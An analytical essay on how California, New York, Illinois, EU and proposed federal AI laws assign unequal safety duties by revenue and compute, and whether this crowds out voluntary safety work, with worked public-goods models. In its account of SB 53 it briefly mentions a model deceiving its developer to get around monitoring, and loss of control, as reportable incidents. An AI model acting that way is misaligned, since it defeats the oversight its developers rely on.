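# Unequal safety duties for AI developers of different size, and their effect on shared risk reduction

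## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Laws in California, New York and Illinois give AI developers heavier or lighter safety duties depending on their yearly revenue and the computing power they use in training. The question is whether these unequal duties raise or lower what developers do, beyond what the law requires, for safety that benefits everyone, and how developers near the thresholds respond. Nobody has measured this directly among AI developers, so the evidence comes from other settings, and the conclusions depend heavily on how well it applies to them.

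Two hypothetical companies, Major and Minor, have trained equally capable models with equal amounts of computing. Major took in $2 billion last year, while Minor is a start-up with almost no revenue. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation). The law classes Major as a "large frontier developer". Major must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it tests for and limits severe risks, and must summarize its risk assessments with each new model. Minor is only a "frontier developer" and must publish a short notice with details such as the release date and intended uses. Both must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the law's civil penalties apply only to Major.

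Major and Minor may each do more than the act requires. Under the act, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to disclose beyond the minimum and to report incidents with models too small for the law to cover. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so Major was probably doing much of this before it was required. Minor might publish a full risk assessment to win customers or because its founders worry about the risks, or it might post only the notice.

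### Why lawmakers go by size

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) likens it to the distance a car has traveled, as opposed to its speed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. A tier is a group of developers that owe the same duties. California's law covers developers that exceed a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and sorts them into two tiers by revenue.

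The most obvious reason to base safety duties on a developer's size is the cost of compliance. A safety framework needs specialists to write it and carry it out, and much of that cost is probably no lower for a company with less revenue. Bommasani and colleagues argue for proportionate duties that organizations can meet and that do not stifle innovation. American law makes similar allowances for small businesses in many fields. The Fair Labor Standards Act, for instance, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from its record-keeping rules.

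Ability to pay is a related reason, but it concerns what Major can afford, not how a duty would affect Minor. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) justified the stricter tier by saying that large frontier developers have more resources.

The argument for compute lines is different. Models that take more compute to train tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer can estimate the compute before training and others can verify it afterwards. Since the largest training runs cost millions of dollars, a compute line also exempts universities and small firms without naming them. But compute is only a rough sign of how much harm a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* that a compute line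 can miss smaller models with harmful capabilities and leave evaluators with too many large, harmless ones to assess. Both works would use compute only as a first filter.

Major and Minor use the same amount of compute, so the argument from compute gives no reason to treat them differently. Only the arguments about money separate them, which is why revenue thresholds attract an objection that compute thresholds do not. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Assembly Committee that the bill should be based on the model's risk, not its developer's size. Their objection has support from Bommasani and colleagues, who had cautioned against general developer-level thresholds because small companies can build powerful models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote to the committee that smaller companies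 are less likely to develop such models and should not carry the burden. That may be true on average, but the argument does not apply to Minor, which has already built one.

### Safety work that others benefit from

Shared risk reduction is safety work that also benefits other developers and the public. The standard reason to expect too little of it is that much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, so companies may lack sufficient incentive to invest in reducing it (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The developer that does the work also gets some of the benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the whole sector. Every developer therefore gains when a rival avoids disaster, but would prefer that the rival pay for the safety work.

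Incident reports are the cheapest form of shared risk reduction. A report can reveal a weakness that several companies' models share, which helps other developers, regulators and users. Reporting takes staff time and embarrasses the developer, and the government pays to have the reports read. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer bears the burden of reporting only when something goes wrong. They also cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and suggest that reporting works best when those who report share an interest in the problem or receive some legal protection. In California, other developers will gain less than they might, because individual reports stay out of public records and the state publishes only a yearly anonymized summary.

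Findings on dangerous capabilities are more useful to a rival. If Major discovers that its model can guide a novice through part of a cyberattack and publishes the finding, Minor, whose model is equally capable, learns what to test for. But Major has paid for the tests, and publishing gives its customers unwelcome news and may help attackers. Sharing the finding only with a restricted circle lowers the risk of helping attackers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for information sharing "even among competitors where needed".

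The benefits of safety research can spread furthest, because any developer can use a published method. Whoever funds the work spends money on salaries and uses chips that could have served customers or trained a stronger model. Small developers can also contribute. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) cites recent work in which safety methods designed on smaller models carried over to larger ones. If this holds widely, Minor's low revenue limits its contribution less than one would think.

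An outside evaluator lets regulators and the public check a developer's claims about itself. The developer usually pays the fee and must also give the evaluator access to its models and commit staff time. California legislators removed from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits from 2030, so full audits remain voluntary in the state. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has since proposed that developers above certain thresholds hire at least one independent evaluator, with a system of ratings and assignment to stop them from seeking out a lenient one.

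Joint restraint demands the most of developers. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme in which developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when a model fails. Everyone benefits from the lower risk, including developers that never joined, but those that slow down may lose their commercial lead. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing development should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Their letter, reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, which Axios invokes in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026),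 each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race in which each company bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies get through the final, most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, and a common rule would extend it to 69 months. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way and the world gets part of the benefit. The figures are not forecasts, but they show why the value of restraint depends on who else joins far more than the value of an incident report does.

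### Voluntary contribution, free-riding and crowding out

A voluntary contribution is shared risk reduction beyond what the law requires of that particular developer. A detailed public risk assessment is therefore voluntary if Minor publishes it, but largely compliance if Major does. Minor's incident reports fall between voluntary contribution and compliance, because the law requires them but sets no civil penalty for failing to report.

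Free-riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing little or nothing. Large firms can free-ride on smaller contributors, as well as the reverse. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that evaluations and tools built by volunteers often benefit large companies that keep their own models closed.

Crowding out occurs when a developer contributes less voluntarily because it, or someone else, is required to contribute. Suppose Major chose to spend 10 units on shared safety before the law, and the law now requires it to spend 8.

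| Major's total after the law | Of which voluntary | Crowding out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 10 | none |
| 14 | 6 | half of the required amount |
| 10 | 2 | the whole required amount |
| 8 | 0 | more than the required amount |

The public ends up with less safety than before only in the last row. In the third row, Major's voluntary contribution has dropped by four fifths, but safety is unchanged. SB 53 may be a real example of this, since Anthropic told the Assembly Committee that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A count of voluntary acts before and after such a law would show a sharp drop, even though nobody had been harmed.

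The starting figure of 10 is not a reliable baseline either. Anthropic also warned that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. If Major would have dropped to 5 without the duty, a total of 8 is a gain. The total should be compared with what would have happened without the duty, or with an equal duty on both companies, but no one can observe either.

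### Three effects and two expectations

Arguments about unequal duties tend to confuse three effects. The first is on extra effort, meaning what Major does beyond its duty. The second is on how Minor, which escapes the heavier duties, behaves, including how much it contributes and whether it limits its growth to keep escaping them. The third is on participation, meaning whether Major and Minor support or join a common scheme.

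Participation and contribution can move in opposite directions. An exemption might persuade Minor to accept a law it would otherwise fight, but also lead it to do less. Joining also doesn't guarantee that a member contributes much. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, in September 2026. Gan expects no slowdown from it because each signatory still has as much to gain from speed as before.

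The history of SB 53 is almost entirely about participation. According to the Assembly Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, while the three trade groups, which still opposed the bill unless amended, objected to it. An exemption can therefore win support from one party and draw objections from another, but this record contains no evidence of what either side later did for safety.

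On one view, lighter duties keep small developers in the scheme. If Minor had to meet all of Major's duties, it might lobby against the law, train models just under the compute threshold, or write a safety framework it doesn't follow. With fewer duties, it stays in contact with the regulator, reports its incidents, and moves to the heavier tier when it has the resources. Major loses little, because it was already doing most of the work, and it gains assurance that other large companies cannot undercut it.

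The opposing view is that a lighter tier leads small developers to think safety is someone else's job. On this view, Minor concludes that it is not responsible for safety because the statute does not list it among those who are. Major sees a competitor with an equally capable model avoid the stricter duties, and cuts its own safety work to the legal minimum. Governor Gavin Newsom came near this position when he vetoed SB 53's predecessor in 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". But he was writing about the public, and the claim that developers draw the same conclusion needs separate evidence.

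Much of the disagreement is about what Minor would do under a heavier duty. Exempting Minor loses a real contribution to safety if it would have complied in earnest, but almost nothing if it would have left or only pretended to comply. The effect of an exemption also depends on whether Major cares about Minor's lighter duty or only about its own costs, and on whether shared safety depends on the least careful developer or on the one that contributes most.

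Different kinds of evidence help answer different parts of the question. A formal model can show which assumptions make Major cut back when Minor is exempt, but not whether those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments can establish cause because they vary the duty and hold everything else fixed, but the participants are volunteers playing for small sums rather than companies with boards and investors. Data from regulated industries cover actual firms with money at stake and are most informative about behavior close to a threshold, though they seldom cover what firms do beyond their duty. Treaties mainly provide evidence about participation, among states that no court can easily compel.

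The conduct of AI developers is the most direct evidence and the hardest to interpret. Large developers differ from small ones in staff, customers and public exposure as well as in legal duties, so a gap between Major's published work and Minor's could exist without any law. Separating the law's effect from the effect of these other differences would require records of voluntary work on both sides of a threshold, from before and after the law, and a set of similar developers that were never subject to it.

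## How current laws and bills divide developers

California, New York and Illinois sort frontier developers by revenue, while the European Union sorts them by compute alone. Major and Minor trained equally capable models with equal compute, so they have the same duties in Europe but different duties in California. Two federal proposals from 2026 combine revenue with spending on AI. Whether the heavier duties apply to a company that has billions from investors but no sales depends on how each proposal combines the two.

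### The three state laws

Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a large technology company cannot avoid this category by moving its AI work into a subsidiary without sales.

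The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists ten subjects that Major's safety framework must cover. They include how Major decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. Major must review the framework every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use. It must also give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

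Minor has other duties beyond its short release notice. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk from its models. The act defines this as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Minor may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of such a danger. It must also report critical safety incidents, but the definition is so narrow that it could go for years with nothing to report. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is harmed, but only if it occurs outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk.

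Only large frontier developers can be fined under the act. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Experiments can test how far people honor duties like Minor's, which carry no fine. Minor still faces some legal risk, because an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees, and the act leaves duties under other laws in place. For Major, $1 million is 0.05% of last year's revenue, so the penalty for a single violation probably matters less than the publicity.

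The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and she signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act instead uses California's categories, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million.

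This change matters to Minor because the original act would have given it the full set of duties if its training runs cost more than $100 million, however little it earned. The amended act requires Minor to provide a transparency report with each new model and to report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only build applications on someone else's model are not frontier developers.

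New York is stricter than California in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Hochul's announcement of the deal. A large frontier developer must also file a disclosure statement and pay a charge before operating a frontier model in the state, and it must renew the statement every two years (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*). Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

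Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) highlights the act's requirement that large frontier developers undergo an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York imposes. Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028. An audit that Major buys today is a voluntary contribution, but from 2028 Illinois will require it, while an audit of Minor will still be voluntary.

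### How the $500 million line came about

SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when it became law. Senator Scott Wiener turned it into a frontier safety bill that July, a month after the governor's expert group published its final report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. At that stage the bill applied only to large developers. An August summary in LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* lists yearly audits by independent third parties among the bill's requirements. The Assembly made its last amendments on September 5, according to the floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), and Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29. By then the revenue threshold had risen from $100 million to $500 million, and the bill no longer required the audits.

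The higher revenue threshold freed frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from having to write a framework. Dropping the audits helped Major. The compromise therefore reduced what the law required of both small and large companies, rather than simply shifting work from small ones to large ones.

California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the higher revenue threshold among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, so it is a poor guide to the revenue at which a company becomes dangerous or can afford a framework. New York and Illinois adopted the same threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway. In effect, a threshold negotiated in California now divides developers across the country.

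California's act requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" need updating, and to report to the legislature. The department can only recommend changes. It must also consider how to ensure that "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced frontier developers," which fixes the purpose of the revenue threshold in advance. Given that purpose, evidence that companies with few resources were building dangerous models would not clearly be a reason to change the threshold.

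The department must also consider how easily a developer can tell, before training starts, which tier it will be in, and whether outsiders can check this. Revenue is a poor measure on both counts, because a fast-growing start-up may not know what it will earn next year and a private company need not publish its accounts. Spending on compute is easier to plan but may be no easier for outsiders to verify.

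### The European Union's compute line

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities." The law presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on criteria such as its capabilities and number of users, and it can amend the threshold as technology changes.

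Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks found. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Major and Minor have all of these duties because each trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP.

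The act gives small firms little relief. Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, but it does not exempt them from the systemic-risk duties. Fines can also be larger relative to a small firm's turnover. Article 101 caps them at 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is $60 million for Major and €15 million for Minor, which is more than Minor's entire yearly turnover. Elsewhere the act gives small companies the lower of two caps, but as adopted in 2024 it did not do so for providers of general-purpose models. The Commission must still keep each fine proportionate, so Minor would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

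Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If Minor took an open model that needed 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would cross that line at 10^25 FLOP of further training. California's SB 53 has no comparable fraction. It counts fine-tuning toward the total, but it defines a frontier developer by the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use. On the natural reading, a small company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model has no duties under SB 53.

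| Law | Tiers | Duties in the lower tier | Added duties in the upper tier | Maximum fine | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Lower: over 10^26 FLOP. Upper: also over $500 million in yearly revenue | Release notice; incident reports within 15 days; no misleading statements on catastrophic risk; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; anonymous channel for staff | $1 million per violation, upper tier only | January 2026 |
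| New York RAISE, as amended | Same as California | Transparency report; incident reports within 72 hours | Safety framework; disclosure statement and charge | $1 million, then $3 million, upper tier | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours; whistleblower protection | Safety framework; yearly independent audit; disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
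| EU AI Act | Lower: general-purpose models. Upper: systemic risk, presumed over 10^25 FLOP | Technical documentation; copyright policy; summary of training data | Testing; risk reduction; incident reports; security | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, both tiers | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

The Illinois fines and reporting deadline come from a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments.

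### The federal proposals

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer, as under the state laws. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

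The bill would require all frontier developers to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It defines incidents more broadly than California does, since unauthorized access to a model's weights would count even if it harmed nobody. The transparency report must include any risk assessments made under the developer's framework, but Minor would not need a framework and so might have no assessments to include.

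A large frontier developer would also need a safety framework, registration with the Commerce Department and a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. On top of that, a very large one would have to hire a government-licensed organization to judge whether the framework is good enough. This evaluator would report at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems the evaluator found.

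Unlike California's law, the bill would fine small developers. Any frontier developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of each violation. If Minor concealed an incident for 30 days past the deadline, it could owe up to $30 million under the bill but no fine under SB 53. Revenue would determine which developers must write frameworks and pay for audits, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier developer's model, regardless of revenue, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

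The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill is meant to override. The bill's tiers would therefore replace the $500 million threshold.

Anthropic's AEGIS draft became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico published a leaked copy. It would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo regular review by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the draft represents the proposals in the company's framework for federal law. That framework, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who have either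 AI revenue above $500 million a year or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion a year. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

The framework requires a developer to meet only one of its two financial tests, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires both. Suppose Minor raises a large sum and spends $1.5 billion on AI research in a year, still with almost no revenue. Suppose also that Major has spent $3 billion on AI development over the last three years, and that each company's latest model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

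| Developer | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | Upper tier | Upper tier | Middle tier | Covered |
| Minor, on a small budget | Lower tier | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Minor, spending $1.5 billion a year | Lower tier | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Covered |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold is a tenth of California's, and its 36-month window makes it even lower in effect. But the Act would still leave the richer Minor in the lowest tier, because a company without sales cannot cross any revenue threshold. Anthropic's framework would cover that company but proposes no duties for developers below its own threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, notes that the leaked draft would override the three state laws on frontier AI. If the final bill kept both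 features, Minor on a small budget could be freed even from the release notice and incident duties it has in California.

### The charge that these rules hurt start-ups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of causing a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole ecosystem. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports both remarks. In August 2026 Sacks attacked the idea of a federal AI testing body, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported. Sacks called it a "DMV for AI," after the American offices that issue driver's licenses, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval. Freedom Bunker's *The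 Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World Woke Up* (2026) quotes him as saying this would lead to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to their own advantage.

Anthropic's framework sets its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. On its own, that threshold could cover companies with small budgets, but a start-up above it has no duties unless it also meets one of the two money tests. If Congress adopted this combined test, the rules would not directly burden most start-ups. SB 53 also places little burden on them, since it requires a short notice and sets no fine.

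Sacks's charge still holds in a narrower form. The start-ups most likely to threaten Anthropic can spend more than $1 billion a year, and the framework would cover them before they had earned anything. Testing delays would hurt them more than a company that already sells a successful model. WIRED raises a similar doubt about the $500 million threshold, saying that a handful of promising start-ups could arguably reach it now that a competitive frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop. Cesar Fernandez, who leads Anthropic's relations with state governments, had told the magazine that he could hardly imagine a start-up doing so.

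### Whether revenue tracks risk

Critics of revenue thresholds argue that a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model safer. The findings in the state laws lend some support to this argument. Both the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and SB 53 include a finding that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks," a standard that doesn't mention revenue. SB 53's findings also refer to sparing "smaller companies behind the frontier." This description doesn't fit Minor, which is small but not behind the frontier.

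Revenue plausibly tracks the risk of users getting weapons advice or carrying out cyberattacks to some extent, because a company with more customers gives more people the chance to misuse its model. It is a much weaker guide to the risk that weights are stolen or that a model escapes control inside the company, since neither requires customers. A poor company may also have worse security than a rich one. Revenue is at best a rough sign of how widely a model is used, and the laws could measure use directly.

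The better defense concerns cost. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way." That is easier to accept for a ten-person company that adapts other firms' models than for a company that has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. New York's first version of RAISE paired that threshold with a compute cost of more than $100 million. If ten specialists who write and carry out a safety framework cost $5 million a year, they would add 5% to a $100 million compute bill. Audits, lawyers and delayed releases would add more, and training at this scale will get cheaper, so the cost argument may grow stronger. For now, it is a better argument for requiring a simpler framework from Minor than for exempting it altogether.

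A revenue threshold also depends on revenue being a good measure of what a company can afford, and often it is not. Investors can give a company billions before it has a product, while a company with revenue just over $500 million may be losing money on every sale. Under the state laws, a company's duties increase sharply after the year in which it crosses the threshold, which gives companies near it a reason to stay below.

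Defenders can also argue that lawmakers can widen the law later. California's legislature took this position in SB 53, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." But in its comments on the draft of California's policy report, LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, warned that a compute threshold can start to miss risky models as training methods improve, and that legislators are likely to leave out a way to update it unless someone pushes for one.

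Laws and bills differ widely in how much power they give regulators to change which developers are covered. The European Commission can change its compute threshold or designate a single model, while California's department can only advise. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds every two years and could raise but not lower them, even though the bill requires them to capture developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft bill would give regulators even less power. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls its rulemaking powers "almost nonexistent," although he considers the bill reasonable overall and sees some merit in limiting powers that a hostile president could abuse.

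Overriding state law makes this worse, because state legislatures have so far moved fastest. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has since promised clearer language to preserve a role for the states in areas such as standards for evaluators (reply reproduced in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That would not by itself let a state extend the heavier duties to smaller developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, if Minor's model proved dangerous, the Commerce Department could suspend it by emergency order, but only Congress could lower the thresholds to put Minor in a heavier tier.

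## Models of unequal contributors to a shared good

The state laws require much more of Major than of Minor, though the two have trained equally capable AI models. Since the 1960s economists have studied how large and small members of a group, mostly citizens or allied countries, share the cost of something that benefits them all. In their models a small member often does less than its share even when no law exempts it. How much an exemption reduces the shared benefit depends largely on how the members' contributions combine.

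### Olson's argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, asked when a member of a group will pay for a good that the others enjoy whether or not they pay. Each member receives a share of the group's gain, and it keeps paying for more of the good only while its share of the extra gain exceeds the extra cost. Suppose Major receives 60% of the two companies' gain from shared safety work and Minor receives 40%. Major stops once another dollar of work would bring the two companies less than about $1.67 in total, because its share would then be worth less than a dollar. Minor would stop earlier, once another dollar would bring them less than $2.50. Major's spending therefore provides more safety work than Minor would have paid for, so Minor pays for none.

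Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he regretted the word's moral overtones. Together, the two developers would do best to keep spending on safety until another dollar brought them a combined benefit of just one dollar. They stop sooner, so they end up with too little safety as well as an uneven split of the cost. The shortfall is smaller when one developer has most of the stake, because that developer keeps spending for longer. Major can't gain much by bargaining either. It can threaten to cut its own safety work unless Minor does more, but Minor has little reason to believe the threat because carrying it out would hurt Major more.

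Olson defined a member's size as how much it gains from the shared good, which is not the same as its revenue. Major has more sales to lose if an accident frightens customers away from AI. But if Minor's investors have paid for a share in enormous future profits, Minor may have just as much at stake. In that case, Olson's argument gives no reason to expect Minor to free-ride on Major.

The extreme result, in which the small member contributes nothing, also depends on ignoring income effects. A company that has already spent heavily on safety values its remaining money more, while a company that gets safety for free is better off and may want to buy more of it. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, accepts that these effects make the results less extreme but maintains that the larger party still tends to carry a disproportionate burden. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966),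 in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, supported this claim with data from NATO and the United Nations.

### A model with two budgets

*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) analyzes a general model that allows for income effects. Each member divides a budget between private spending and a shared good, taking the others' contributions as given. Under weak assumptions, the model has exactly one Nash equilibrium, a set of contributions where no member can gain by changing only its own.

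In an invented example of the model, Major has a budget of 100 and Minor, which has generous investors, has 80. Each company's payoff is the money it keeps multiplied by the total that the two spend on shared safety. A company's payoff is therefore zero if it keeps no money or if neither company spends anything on safety.

If Major spends one more unit on safety, its payoff falls by the current total and rises by the amount of money it still keeps. It should therefore keep spending until what it keeps equals the total. The same rule holds for Minor. Both companies satisfy this rule only when Major gives 40 and Minor gives 20. The total is then 60, each company keeps 60, and each has a payoff of 60 × 60 = 3600.

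Major has 56% of the money but does 67% of the safety work, which is a milder form of Olson's pattern. Together, the companies also spend less than the 90 that would maximize their combined payoffs.

The two companies end up equally well off although Major started with 20 more. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the research that followed, proves that members with the same preferences who all contribute must end up with the same private spending and the same payoff. It also proves a version of neutrality, the model's best-known result. If money moves from one contributor to another, and the amount is less than the first was contributing, total contributions stay the same. Suppose Major hands Minor 10 units, so that both have 90. Each now gives 30, the total is still 60 and both payoffs are still 3600. In this model, a levy on large developers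 to subsidize small ones adds no safety as long as both were already contributing.

Neutrality fails when a company contributes nothing. Minor gives nothing, as in Olson's extreme case, unless its budget exceeds the 50 that Major would provide alone. Start-ups with no sales and modest funding may well be in this position. They would then publish less safety work than large developers even without any law, and an exemption could not reduce their contribution further.

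### What different duties do

In this example, a duty is a minimum contribution, so each company may give more. Contributions and payoffs under four sets of duties are as follows.

| Duty | Major gives | Minor gives | Total | Major's payoff | Minor's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 20 | 60 | 3600 | 3600 |
| 50 on Major only | 50 | 15 | 65 | 3250 | 4225 |
| 40 on each | 40 | 40 | 80 | 4800 | 3200 |
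| 50 on Major, 30 on Minor | 50 | 30 | 80 | 4000 | 4000 |

When the law makes Major raise its contribution from 40 to 50, Minor cuts its own from 20 to 15 because Major now provides more safety. Minor's cut offsets half of Major's increase, so the total rises by only 5. This effect is called crowding out, and it can happen even if Minor does not think that safety is someone else's job.

A duty on Major to give 30 would change nothing, because Major already gives 40, just as SB 53 may have changed little for developers that already did what it requires. Such a duty can still be useful if one company can commit before the other. Suppose Major could announce its spending for the year and could not revise it. It would do best to give only 10, because Minor would then give 35, and Major's payoff would rise to 4050 while the total fell to 45. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* derives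 a general result for a related model: when efforts add up, letting one party move first never raises reliability and may lower it. A duty of 40 would prevent Major from committing to 10 and keep the total at 60, even though it requires no more than Major gave in the original equilibrium.

Equal duties of 40 raise the total to 80, and so do duties of 50 for Major and 30 for Minor. Under equal duties, Minor's payoff drops to 3200, which is worse than having no law, while Major gains more than Minor loses. Under the unequal duties, both gain 400. Any split of the 80 in which Major's duty is between 45 and 55 leaves both better off than with no duties. A lighter duty for Minor therefore secures its consent to a scheme it would otherwise oppose, without reducing safety.

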